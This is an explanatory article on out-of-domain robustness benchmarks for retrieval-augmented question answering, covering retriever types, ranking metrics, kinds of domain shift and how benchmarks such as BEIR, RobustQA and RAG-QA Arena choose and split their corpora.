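# Out-of-domain robustness benchmarks for retrieval-augmented question answering

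## How retrieval-augmented question answering works and what makes a test out-of-domain

Retrieval-augmented question answering systems answer questions from a collection of documents, called the corpus, such as Wikipedia, a medical archive, a finance forum or a company's manuals. A search component, the retriever, finds text relevant to the question, and a language model, the answer generator, writes an answer from that text. The search step is needed because the corpus is normally far too large for the model to read for every question.

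Older papers call the task open-domain question answering, where "open" means that the question comes without a document. Such a system doesn't necessarily work in every domain. Researchers trained and tested most of these systems on Wikipedia or general web pages, and a good score there is weak evidence of how a system would handle a medical archive. An out-of-domain test gives better evidence because its questions, documents or answers follow a different distribution from the system's training data.

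### One question through a system

*RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering seven subject areas, opens with the example question "why should a company go public?" Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages of at most 100 words, which turns the benchmark's finance collection of 57,638 documents into 105,777 passages. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of retrieval alone, gives the average length of a document in that collection as about 132 words, so this crude cutting can put an ordinary post's claim in one passage and its reasons in the next. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), whose set-up later benchmarks copied, reports that fixed-length passages worked better than natural paragraphs, at least on Wikipedia.

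Next the system indexes the passages so that it can search them quickly. The index can be a table that maps each word to the passages containing it, or a list of numbers for each passage. When a question comes in, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it and returns the top k. Han and colleagues mostly set k to 5. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the first results.

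Three documents in the example help with the question. The first explains that the market may value a growing company well above its present cash flow, which makes employees with stock options wealthier. According to the second, a company goes public to raise money for investment or to pay off its existing shareholders, and public shares are easy to buy and sell. The third gives the reason as "get money".

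The generator then receives the question and the retrieved passages in one prompt and writes its answer word by word, each word depending on the words before it and on the passages. The prompt in *RAG-QA Arena* also includes an instruction to decline if the model can't find an answer. Older systems used a reader instead of a generator. The reader scored each word of a passage as a possible start or end of the answer and copied out the best span. Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to mark such spans, like "Get money", for *RobustQA*, the forerunner of *RAG-QA Arena*. For the later benchmark, annotators merged the spans into a written reference answer: a company goes public to raise money, because its shares trade easily and it can issue new ones, and also to create wealth for employees with options. No single document contains all of that, so if the retriever finds only the third,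 the generator has enough information for a true answer but not a complete one.

### What each kind of retriever learns

BM25 is a keyword-matching formula, and it needs no training. For every word that question and passage share, it adds a weight, which is larger if the word is rare in the collection and if the passage repeats it. *Okapi BM25*, a section of a textbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2008, builds up to this form:

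score = sum over shared words of log(N/n) × (k1 + 1)f / (k1(1 − b + bL/A) + f)

Here N is the number of passages, n the number containing the word, f the count of the word in this passage, L the passage's length and A the average length; k1 and b are constants. With k1 at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. The system recounts N, n and A in each new collection, so "company" carries little weight in a finance corpus and a lot in a cooking forum. Only k1 and b are carried over from other collections. BM25's weakness is what Thakur and colleagues call the lexical gap. A passage about "floating on the stock exchange" may be what the asker needs but share no useful word with the question. This happens in any domain, but presumably more often where the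 askers and the writers use different vocabularies, as patients and clinicians do.

A dense retriever tries to close this gap by turning question and passage into one vector each and ranking by how similar the vectors are. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a sentence about an actor playing "the villain Sauron" answers. Their retriever consists of two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, one for questions and one for passages. Each outputs 768 numbers, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score sim(q, p). Training minimises

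−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + sum over p⁻ of exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ) ]

where p⁺ is a passage that answers the question and each p⁻ is one that supposedly doesn't. In a batch of 128 questions, every question treats the other 127 questions' passages as wrong answers, and gets one harder case besides: a passage that BM25 ranks highly although it lacks the answer. So the retriever learns from examples which wordings belong near each other and which features of a passage matter for which sort of question. All of this can fail to transfer. If the training pairs were mostly short factual questions about people and places, nothing in them pushed "go public" towards "float" or "list", and the system has to rely on whatever BERT picked up in pretraining. The passage vector is also fixed before any question arrives, so the system can't make up for a poor one later.

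The usual type of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and passage together as a single input, so every word of one can affect how the model treats every word of the other. *RocketQA* (2020) describes this design as more capable than two separate encoders but inefficient. Because the input includes the question, nothing can be computed in advance, and ranking the whole finance collection would take 105,777 runs of the model per question. In *RobustQA*, Han and colleagues therefore used BM25 to pick 100 passages and ran the cross-encoder only on those. The cross-encoder learns what counts as an answer from labelled pairs. If the labels came from factual questions, it may rank a forum post that argues for an opinion too low. It also can't recover a passage that BM25 left out of the 100.

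Late interaction sits between these designs. Khattab and Zaharia introduced it in *ColBERT* (2020), and it keeps one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole passage. Each question token looks for its best match in the passage, and the score adds up those best matches:

score = sum over question tokens i of the maximum, over passage tokens j, of similarity(i, j)

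*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) shows that the formula reduces to plain keyword matching if similarity is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise. The matching step has no trainable parameters. All the learning is in the encoders that produce the token vectors, which *ColBERT* trains on triples of a query, a relevant document and an irrelevant one. An unfamiliar technical term can probably still match the same term in a passage, even if the encoder represents its meaning poorly, but its vector is learned and, like any other, can mislead in a new domain. The standard score also weights every question token equally, as *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) points out, whereas BM25 would give "should" almost no weight. *SmallReason-ColBERT* adds a small trained component to weight the tokens, and those weights also have to transfer to the new domain. Late interaction uses a lot of memory.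 *ColBERTv2* (2021), the retriever in *RAG-QA Arena*, shrinks the stored vectors, and *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) recommends using ColBERT only to rerank BM25's results when the collection is large.

### Natural Questions and MS MARCO

Many of the examples that retrievers learn from come from two datasets. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) took queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, and kept those with a Wikipedia page in the top five results. Their filters favoured questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" and dropped most that began with "how to". Annotators then removed questions that were ambiguous or sought an opinion. For the rest, they marked a paragraph, table or list containing the answer, if the page had one, and a short answer within it, typically a name or other entity. Karpukhin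 and colleagues turned the dataset into a search problem over 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, after removing tables, infoboxes and lists.

"Why should a company go public?" could not have been included in Natural Questions because, at six words, it is too short. An annotator might well also have rejected it as a request for opinions. The dataset does contain some "why" questions, but the one that Kwiatkowski and colleagues print, about how Queen Elizabeth signed her name, has a marked paragraph and no short answer.

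*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) is broader. It contains about a million questions from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with typing errors left in, and 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, an editor saw around ten passages that Bing had found, wrote an answer from them and marked the ones used. About one question in sixty contains the word "why", and more than half require a description rather than a name or number. The editors didn't have to mark every useful passage, and Bajaj and colleagues warn that some unmarked passages probably also answer the question. A retriever trained on these labels will therefore sometimes learn to rank a good passage too low.

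Developers who train on one of these datasets hold back some of its questions for testing. Thakur and colleagues observe that most earlier work tested systems only on the dataset they were trained on. But the held-back questions went through the same search engine and filters as the training questions, the same sort of annotator marked the answers, and the passages come from the same pool. Suppose a retriever has learned to favor encyclopedic paragraphs with a proper name near the top. This helps on Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia test contains hardly any cases where it would hurt. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that has learned to find answers from one that has learned what Wikipedia answers look like, although the difference would quickly show in their results on a finance forum.

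The training dataset is the source domain, and the unfamiliar test set is the target domain. If the system gets no training examples from the target domain, the test is zero-shot. Whether a test is out-of-domain depends on both the system and the test, so the same test can be further from one system's source domain than from another's. For a dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, the finance collection differs in its documents (posts instead of encyclopedia articles), its questions (reasons and advice instead of facts) and its answers (phrases and arguments instead of names). The difference is smaller for a retriever trained on MS MARCO, since Bing users also ask for explanations and some of the web pages surely deal with money. BM25 has no source domain except any dataset used to tune its two constants.

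### Scoring the ranking

Two measures of retrieval matter most here. The first, hit@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages counts as correct. Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k accuracy and count a passage as correct if it contains a span that answers the question. The measure suits a system that needs one good passage. It ignores the order within the top k and gives no extra credit for a second or third useful passage, though the company question needs more than one. If the scorer checks only for the wording of the answer, it can also count a passage that doesn't answer the question. For example, a post on how to get money back from a broker contains "get money".

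The other measure, nDCG@10, takes the order of results into account. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) argued in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* that a relevant document should count for less the further down the list it appears, because people are less likely to look at it. In the standard version, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) define in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, a relevant passage at rank r contributes its relevance grade divided by the logarithm of 1 + r. The sum over the top ten passages is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

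If a question has two relevant passages, both with grade 1, and the retriever ranks them 1st and 4th, the first adds 1/log2(2) = 1 to the DCG and the second adds 1/log2(5) = 0.431, for a total of 1.431. The best ranking would put them 1st and 2nd, for a DCG of 1 + 1/log2(3) = 1.631, so nDCG@10 is 1.431/1.631 = 0.877. Hit@5 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the retriever missed the second passage, while nDCG@10 would drop to 0.613.

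Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for all of *BEIR* because it works with both yes-or-no and graded labels, so they could use one measure across very different datasets. The score also depends on the version of the formula and on the labels. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula divides by the logarithm of r itself and leaves rank 1 undiscounted; with base 2, the ranking above would score 0.75. The labels matter more. If an annotator identifies a third relevant passage that the retriever missed, the ideal rises to 2.131 and the score of the same ranking falls from 0.877 to 0.671.

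### When a score falls

A system that does well on Natural Questions may do poorly on finance questions for several reasons. For the company question, the retriever may have returned posts about public transport companies and none of the three documents. Or it may have found all three, but the generator wrote only about employees' options or declined to answer. The answer may also have been fine but received a low score. As Han and colleagues note in *RAG-QA Arena*, a well-written paragraph shares few words with short extracted answers like "get money", so its token F1, a measure of word overlap, is very low. Using a language model as judge avoids that problem, but the model can make mistakes of its own.

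A score can fall on a new corpus because of retrieval, answering, or the way the test scores answers. These problems have very different remedies, and a developer can't tell from a single end-to-end score which one to try. Giving the generator oracle passages, which are known to contain the answer, removes the retrieval error but not the scoring error.

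## The ways a new domain can differ, and how the difference is measured

The finance collection differs from Natural Questions in its documents, questions and expected answers, so nobody can tell from a lower score which difference caused it. The three can also change separately, and a few experiments come close to changing only one.

### Changing one part at a time

In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2023) kept the questions and answers of Natural Questions but changed the documents, searching an index that mixed Wikipedia with medical abstracts, news stories, Japanese statutes and posts from Stack Overflow and Reddit. Spider, a dense retriever, found a passage containing the answer among its top 100 for 83.4% of the questions with Wikipedia alone and 68.2% with the mixed index. BM25 fell only from 78.1% to 77.5%. Spider tended to pick short passages, and setting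 a minimum length of 50 words restored its original performance, so the unfamiliar subjects don't seem to have been the main problem.

Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, varied the training data instead. They trained one type of dense retriever on MS MARCO's passages, once with MS MARCO's questions and once with those of Natural Questions, and tested both versions on six unfamiliar datasets. Their score, MRR@10, is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none. On a scale of 100, the retriever averaged 37.4 when trained with MS MARCO's questions and 29.2 with those of Natural Questions. The gap was wider on the finance questions, at 33.5 against 17.9. Keeping the questions of Natural Questions but replacing Wikipedia with MS MARCO's passages lowered the average from 33.1 to 29.2.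 The choice of questions therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice of documents, at least for these two sources. The new combinations had no human labels, so Ren and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained the short answer, and some of the gap in both comparisons may come from wrong labels.

The expected answers can change while everything else stays the same. *RobustQA* and *RAG-QA Arena* largely share their finance questions and documents, but the reference answers are short spans in *RobustQA* and written paragraphs in *RAG-QA Arena*.

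### Four kinds of shift

Dua and colleagues classify such changes using four terms from machine-learning theory. Here x is a question with its passages, y is the answer, and s and t mark the source and target domains.

- No shift: p_s(x) = p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)
- Concept shift: p_s(x) = p_t(x), but p_s(y|x) ≠ p_t(y|x)
- Covariate shift: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x), but p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)
- Full shift: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) ≠ p_t(y|x)

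Here p(x) is how often a given combination of question and passages occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that each answer is the expected one for that combination. Moving from *RobustQA* to *RAG-QA Arena* is a concept shift, because the expected answer changes while the question and posts stay the same. Moving from encyclopedia questions to software questions would be a covariate shift if the expected answer were still a short name from the passage.

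The scheme doesn't quite separate the three parts. Because x contains both the question and the passages, a covariate shift could come from new documents, new questions or both. Also, p_s(y|x) has no definite value for an x that never occurs in the source domain. For example, Natural Questions contains no finance forum posts, so we can't tell from it how its annotators would have answered a question using one. In practice, researchers have to use a model trained on the source data as a substitute for the source domain.

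### The generalizability test

A direct check would compare the source-trained model with one trained on the target domain, but that takes many labelled examples. Dua and colleagues propose a test that needs only about 100. They run the source-trained retriever and reader on these examples and measure how much higher the right passage and answer score than the alternatives.

1. Put the passages from all the examples into one pool. For each question q, the retriever gives every passage c in the pool a score R(q, c). Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities: p(c|q) = R(q, c) / sum over the pool of R(q, c_k).
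2. Measure how far these probabilities are from the uniform distribution, which treats all passages alike, and from the gold distribution, which puts everything on the correct passage. Average each distance over the questions.
3. Put the answers from all the examples into another pool. For each question, multiply the reader's probabilities for the successive tokens of an answer to get the likelihood of that answer, and divide by the total over the pool.
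4. Measure how far the answer probabilities are from uniform, and subtract this from the same distance on source-domain examples, which was 0.2925.

The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least probability, multiplied by how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the pool has four passages, each one unit from the others, and the retriever gives 0.7 to the correct one and 0.1 to each of the others. Its distance from uniform is 0.45, the amount that would have to leave the correct passage, and its distance from gold is 0.3, so it is closer to gold. If it gave 0.28 to the correct passage and 0.24 to each of the others, it would be 0.03 from uniform and 0.72 from gold.

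For the answer step, Dua and colleagues use the source domain as the reference point instead of gold, because the reader's distribution was closer to uniform even on that domain. They suggest this happened because the reader, unlike a retriever, was never trained to contrast right answers with wrong ones, and because the pool contains only well-formed answers, which all look fairly plausible.

| Dataset and documents | Retriever: from uniform | Retriever: from gold | Difference | Reader: from uniform | 0.2925 minus this | Label |
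|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, Wikipedia | 0.804 | 0.187 | 0.61 | 0.299 | 0.00 | No shift |
| BioASQ, PubMed | 0.648 | 0.345 | 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.17 | Concept |
| Quasar-T, Reddit | 0.598 | 0.396 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.16 | Concept |
| NewsQA, news stories | 0.399 | 0.596 | -0.19 | 0.113 | 0.18 | Full |
| Quasar-S, Stack Overflow | 0.166 | 0.836 | -0.66 | 0.216 | 0.07 | Covariate |
| CliCR, PubMed | 0.060 | 0.945 | -0.88 | 0.057 | 0.23 | Full |

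The paper's subscripts and superscripts are inconsistent, but the raw distances show which way the inequalities run. The differences are the published values, truncated. For the retriever, a positive difference means that its probabilities are closer to gold than to uniform, and p(x) counts as matching. For the reader, a difference near zero means that it is about as decisive as on its source domain, and p(y|x) counts as matching, while a clearly positive difference means that it is less decisive.

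The decision tree checks the retriever first, then the reader. BioASQ, a set of questions by biomedical experts, has a positive retriever difference of 0.30, so the input matches. Its reader difference of 0.17 isn't close to zero, so the answers don't match, and it has a concept shift. SearchQA has a retriever difference of 0.61 and a reader difference of 0.00, so it has no shift. Quasar-S, which consists of software questions, fails the retriever step at -0.66, but its reader difference of 0.07 counts as near zero, so it has a covariate shift. CliCR, built from clinical case reports, fails both steps, with a retriever difference of -0.88 and a reader difference of 0.23, so it has a full shift.

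Dua and colleagues give no cut-off for "near zero". They count 0.07 as near zero but not 0.16, and another threshold would change some of these labels. The two retriever distances also add up to about 1 for every dataset, so comparing them only shows whether the distance from uniform is above 0.5, and NewsQA is not far below that at 0.40.

The small pool is a bigger worry, because picking the right passage from it is much easier than finding that passage among millions of abstracts. In the full collections, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, DPR, found an answer-bearing passage in its top 100 for about 50% of the questions in both BioASQ and Quasar-S, although the test counts only BioASQ's input as matching. But BM25 managed 62% on BioASQ and 83% on Quasar-S, so Quasar-S is much easier to search, and DPR's 50% there is a poor result. DPR trailed BM25 by 8 to 16 points on the three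 datasets whose input counts as matching, and by 21 to 39 points on the other three. Six datasets aren't many, but the retriever half of the test does seem to detect a real difference.

The measure reflects how well a particular model fits the new data, which can be quite different from how much the texts differ. BioASQ and CliCR both use PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, but the input counts as matching for one and not for the other, probably because of the questions. BioASQ asks, for example, which disease involves Lewy bodies, while CliCR has sentences with a gap to fill, such as "__ is a known cause of koilonychia". Thakur and colleagues, however, name BioASQ as an example of a large domain shift.

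The test also doesn't measure how common each type of question is, because the retriever step handles one question at a time. It detects a new mix of questions only if the mix disrupts the retriever or the reader. This may be why SearchQA is labelled "no shift" although its questions are clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. A dataset with that label can still show a loss in performance. The source-trained reader reached a token F1 of 34.6 on SearchQA, compared with 60.3 for a reader trained on SearchQA itself. Dua and colleagues mainly use the labels to predict which kind of adaptation will help.

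### Comparing the words

A cheaper approach leaves the models out and compares word frequencies. For *BEIR*, Thakur and colleagues used weighted Jaccard similarity. If S_k and T_k are the shares of word k among all the words of the source and target datasets,

J(S, T) = sum over k of min(S_k, T_k) / sum over k of max(S_k, T_k)

The result is 1 for identical word frequencies and 0 for datasets with no word in common. In *COCO-DR*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) found an average similarity of 0.346 between MS MARCO's documents and those of the *BEIR* datasets. Because each dataset's word shares add up to 1, this value means that the shared part, the sum of the minima, is about 51% of the text.

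Han and colleagues compared the domains of *RobustQA* by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical frequencies and has no upper limit:

KL(T, S) = sum over k of T_k × log(T_k / S_k)

KL divergence depends on the ratios between word frequencies in the two domains, whereas Jaccard similarity depends on the differences. Suppose one word makes up 1% of the target text and 0.01% of the source text, and another makes up 2% and 1%. Both differ by about one percentage point, so they affect J almost equally. With natural logarithms, however, the first word adds 0.046 to the KL divergence and the second only 0.014. This makes KL divergence more sensitive to jargon that the source domain hardly contains. But a single target word that is missing from the source makes the sum infinite, so whoever computes it has to adjust the zero counts. KL(T, S) also generally differs from KL(S,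 T), so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. In *RobustQA*, SearchQA and the forum posts about writing were closest to Natural Questions, and the technology posts were furthest away.

Neither measure accounts for word meaning. Dua and colleagues give the example of "plant", which can mean a power station in Wikipedia but usually means something that grows in PubMed. A word count treats "plant" as shared vocabulary, but the word misled the dense retriever. The lexical gap makes the opposite error, counting "float" and "go public" as different words even though they can mean the same thing. Neither formula includes word order or passage length, although length caused problems for Spider.

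Still, the counts have some predictive value. Ren and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in each set of questions, excluding words like "the", and computed the weighted Jaccard similarity between the source and target sets. With a few exceptions, retrievers tended to do better on a target dataset when their training questions shared more of its vocabulary. The pattern for documents was similar.

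### Question types and answer lengths

Questions are often so short that their type is more informative than their vocabulary. Ren and colleagues used fixed rules to sort them into nine types. In Natural Questions, 40.1% are "who" questions and 0.2% are "why" questions. In the finance dataset, 0.3% are "who" questions, 6.9% are "why" questions, 20.4% are yes-or-no questions, and 38.4% aren't phrased as questions. The Jaccard formula can also be applied to these shares, and gives a similarity of 0.19 between the finance questions and Natural Questions, but 0.51 between the finance questions and MS MARCO. Yu and colleagues used the same nine types and found an average similarity of 0.324 between MS MARCO and the *BEIR* datasets.

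Han and colleagues used only two question types. A question counts as factoid if it begins with "what" or contains a phrase like "who", "when" or "how many", and as reasoning if it contains one like "why", "how to" or "how does". They admit that the rules aren't perfect. One of their examples, "What techniques, tricks or otherwise have you used to get upgrades on flights?", counts as factoid because it begins with "what", though it asks for advice. They left SearchQA out of the comparison because more than 90% of its clues fit neither pattern.

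Han and colleagues compared the average length of answers, which is 2.3 words in Natural Questions, 8.7 for technology and 9.4 for finance. Question lengths differ much less, averaging 9.2, 9.3 and 11.2 words. Answer length partly reflects the instructions to annotators, so different instructions would have produced a different measured shift from the same posts. *RobustQA* annotators had to mark the shortest span that conveyed the meaning, normally no more than 16 words.

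Length is also a poor measure of content. BioASQ's answers average 2.4 words, about the same as in Natural Questions, and most of its questions are also factoid. By these simple measures, BioASQ combines new documents with familiar questions and answers. The generalizability test gave the opposite result, with matching input and shifted answers. Both can be right, because "Parkinson's disease" is as short as a film star's name, but a reader trained on Wikipedia questions may assign it a lower probability.

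### Unfamiliar or just harder

Retrieval scores depend partly on how easy a collection is to search, so a fall in scores as distance grows does not by itself validate the distance measure. Han and colleagues observe that retrieval in *RobustQA* held up best on SearchQA and writing, the two domains closest to Natural Questions in vocabulary. DPR's hit@5 was 74.1% on SearchQA and 52.7% on writing, but only 21.3% on technology. However, BM25, which learned nothing from Natural Questions, follows the same pattern, with 76.0%, 61.1% and 34.4%, so part of the difference must come from the collections themselves. DPR also trails BM25 by 8.3 points on writing and 7.7 on finance, whereas one would expect a smaller gap on writing if it were the more familiar domain.

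Yu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing each dataset's similarity to MS MARCO with the difference between a dense retriever's score and BM25's on that dataset. They still find that the less a dataset resembles MS MARCO, in documents or in question types, the further dense retrievers tend to fall behind BM25. This is better evidence than raw scores, but it would be misleading if some datasets' labels favoured keyword matching.

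People can also serve as the baseline. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares scores on SQuAD, a test in which the model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and copies out the answer, with scores on a new test set from Amazon reviews. The model SpanBERT fell from 88.8% to 70.6% exact matches. But three human answerers also lost 8 to 11 points, so perhaps half of the model's drop had nothing to do with its training. The drop also varies between models. Two that both scored 89.9% on SQuAD fell to 74.1% and 53.9%, so one model's drop is a poor measure of how far apart two domains are.

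### What authors call out-of-domain

Researchers use "out-of-domain" for all of these changes, often without saying which one they mean. In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an answer generator on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They label five other question sets out-of-domain, including TriviaQA and PopQA. For all of these sets, the system searches the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia (about 21 million passages). Dua and colleagues called tests of this kind "conservative" in 2023.

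In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) move further from the source domain, but only in the questions. They used 150,000 general examples to train a component that weights the words of retrieved text, then tested it on medical exam and research questions without further training. The documents again came from Wikipedia and were retrieved with BM25.

| Test | Documents | Questions | Expected answers |
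|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five new question sets | Same Wikipedia passages | New sets, general knowledge | Short phrases, as in training |
| Chen and colleagues, medical questions | Wikipedia | Medical exams and research | Exam options, or yes and no |
| Han and colleagues, BioASQ | PubMed abstracts | Mostly factual, as in training | Short, as in training |
| Han and colleagues, finance | Forum posts | Mostly advice and reasons | Longer phrases |

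These tests are all legitimate, but they support different conclusions. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.01% on the medical questions with the largest model. A hospital that wants to search its own archive learns little from this, because no part of the system had to find or read a clinical document. The result is more useful to someone who wants to answer medical questions from an encyclopedia. Likewise, Sun and colleagues' results are evidence that a generator can handle new questions, but not that it can handle forum posts.

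Yu and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a retriever that has seen no questions or relevance labels from the target domain, but they do train theirs on the target documents beforehand, so only the questions are new to it. They argue that this is realistic because a developer must have the documents to index them but typically has only a few example questions. A developer can therefore measure the change in documents before launch, but may have to wait for real users to measure the change in questions.

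## Choosing the document collections and domains

Most benchmark builders reuse datasets that other researchers have released, so their choice of domains depends partly on what is available. They also decide how large each corpus is, where to split the documents, and whether a system searches the domains separately or all at once. These decisions can change a system's score as much as a new subject does.

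### What the main benchmarks contain

*MultiReQA* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020) turned eight question-answering datasets into search tasks. It split each dataset's documents into sentences, and a system had to find the sentence containing the answer. Five tasks had training data. The other three, on biomedical research, school science and relations between entities, were for testing only.

Guo and colleagues left out four datasets, including NewsQA and DuoRC, because most of the questions in them are too vague without the original document. For example, NewsQA's "Where was Forrest killed?" makes sense when asked about one news story but is too vague for searching half a million. Dua and colleagues did include NewsQA, and their dense retriever, Spider, found a passage containing the answer for only 9.6% of the questions. BM25, which can at least match names, found one for 51%. Vague questions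 may lower both scores, but they don't explain the gap between them.

Thakur and colleagues objected that five of MultiReQA's eight tasks use Wikipedia and six have fewer than 100,000 candidate sentences. They chose the 18 datasets of *BEIR* to vary in task, domain, difficulty and annotation method. Crowd workers labelled some datasets, experts labelled others, and online communities labelled the rest, so the bias of one method shouldn't affect every result. Thakur and colleagues also looked for tasks that existing systems hadn't solved. That makes sense for comparing systems, but the average over *BEIR* therefore doesn't estimate how a system would do on a typical new collection. They list only three of the 18 datasets under question answering, and two of those use Wikipedia. Other tasks include finding duplicate questions and predicting which papers a given paper cites.

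For *RobustQA*, Han and colleagues wanted corpora other than Wikipedia, with answers that could be copied directly from a passage. BioASQ and SearchQA already met both conditions. The other six domains come from two retrieval datasets, FiQA for finance and LoTTE for the other five, and annotators added the answers. The corpora range from 57,638 finance documents to 15.6 million biomedical ones.

In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025), Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues complained that earlier benchmarks usually drew on one to three sources. Their benchmark covers 13 domains from eight sources. It reuses the finance and LoTTE questions and adds film plots, university course syllabi, IBM support notes and research on Covid-19. The film questions come from DuoRC. Guo and colleagues had rejected these as too vague, so Misrahi and colleagues put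 the film's name in front of each question.

For *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled new corpora on five programming topics that had appeared on the question site Stack Overflow since 2023, such as the software library LangChain and the game engine Godot 4. For each topic, they used the other tags on its questions to choose four to ten public code repositories. One repository wouldn't be enough because a question about LangChain, for example, may need the manual of the database it connects to. Even so, on average 11.8% of the questions had no relevant document in the corpus, and the researchers removed these questions.

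| Benchmark | Domains or tasks | Origin of the documents | Smallest and largest corpus | Unit retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiReQA*, Guo and colleagues | 8 | 5 use Wikipedia | 3,301 to 454,836 sentences | Sentence |
| *BEIR*, Thakur and colleagues | 18 | 5 use Wikipedia | 3,633 to 14.9 million documents | Whole document |
| *RobustQA*, Han and colleagues | 8 | 4 datasets | 57,638 to 15.6 million documents | Up to 100 words |
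| Misrahi and colleagues | 13 | 8 sources | Up to about 58 million abstracts | Mostly 100 words or 1,000 characters |
| *FreshStack*, Thakur and colleagues | 5 | 4 to 10 repositories each | 25,482 to 117,288 passages | Up to 2,048 tokens |

### Eight domains from four sources

Five of *RobustQA*'s eight domains (lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing) come from LoTTE, whose text comes from StackExchange. They cover different subjects, but all consist of questions and replies posted in much the same style. How well a retriever handles such posts would therefore affect its results in all five domains, and training on StackExchange would give it an advantage in each. An average over the eight domains gives StackExchange a weight of five-eighths.

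DPR, the dense retriever trained on Natural Questions, has an average hit@5 of 39.9% over the eight domains, or 42.7% if each of the four sources counts once. The difference is small, and the five StackExchange domains do differ from one another, since DPR did far better on writing than on technology. But the eight domains include only four kinds of document, so eight results may give a false sense of precision about how much a system's performance varies between kinds.

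The 13 domains of Misrahi and colleagues include the same five. Two more are the 2023 and 2024 editions of BioASQ, which use the same medical abstracts. Different benchmarks also share datasets. FiQA appears in *BEIR*, *RobustQA*, and the suite of Misrahi and colleagues, so a retriever's poor results on finance in all three are not independent.

Benchmarks that include the same dataset can use different corpora, though. Every benchmark in the table except *FreshStack* includes BioASQ, but the corpus contains 14,158 sentences in *MultiReQA*, 14.9 million abstracts in *BEIR*, 37.4 million passages in *RobustQA*, and about 58 million abstracts in Misrahi and colleagues' benchmark. BioASQ scores from two of these benchmarks are hardly comparable, even for the same retriever.

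### Questions that need the collection

An unfamiliar corpus adds little to a benchmark if a system can answer the questions without it. For the BioASQ questions, Dua and colleagues gave their reader passages from Wikipedia instead of PubMed. Its token F1 fell only from 40.5 to 35.2, so Wikipedia apparently covers many of these expert questions. Switching to Wikipedia for NewsQA lowered F1 from 18.6 to 6.3, so those questions depend much more on their own documents.

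Misrahi and colleagues included film plots, syllabi and IBM notes to deal with this problem. They call these sets "context-critical" and write that a model can't answer the questions from its own knowledge. For example, a model is unlikely to remember the grading scheme of a particular course, and a retriever can easily find the right kind of paragraph from the wrong course. Their results are less clear. Without any documents, Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, scored 0.32 on the films, 0.40 on the syllabi and 0.49 on the IBM notes, as graded by a language model on a scale from 0 to 1. With retrieval, its score rose to 0.63 on the films and 0.59 on the IBM notes but fell to 0.26 on the syllabi.

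Retrieval unexpectedly lowered the syllabus score. One likely reason is that some reference answers in that set are "No/insufficient information", which a model with no documents can match by responding that it lacks the information. For the IBM notes, the closed-book score may partly reflect public web pages in the training data or a lenient judge, since a model with an eighth of the parameters scored 0.52, slightly more than the larger one. The film questions come closest to working as intended. Testing whether a set depends on its documents seems safer than inferring this from the subject, and a closed-book run is an easy way to do it.

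### Where to cut the documents

The benchmarks also differ in how they split documents into passages for retrieval. Han and colleagues split them every 100 words. Misrahi and colleagues did the same for several corpora, but let neighbouring passages overlap by 20 words so that a sentence at the boundary is less likely to lose its context. They split syllabi and IBM notes every 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 200, and put the course title at the start of each syllabus passage because a paragraph on grading could otherwise belong to any course.

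These choices affect what a measure like hit@5 means. Five passages from *RobustQA* contain at most 500 words, whereas five from *FreshStack* can contain over 10,000 tokens. A longer passage is more likely to include the answer, but the generator has to find it in more text.

In *BEIR*, systems retrieve whole documents, but the neural models could process only the first 512 tokens of each. This makes little difference for most of the datasets. In one of the two news collections, however, the average document has 635 words, so the end of a typical article is cut off. BM25 uses the full text, which may explain some of its advantage on long documents. Splitting the articles into passages would remove that part of the advantage.

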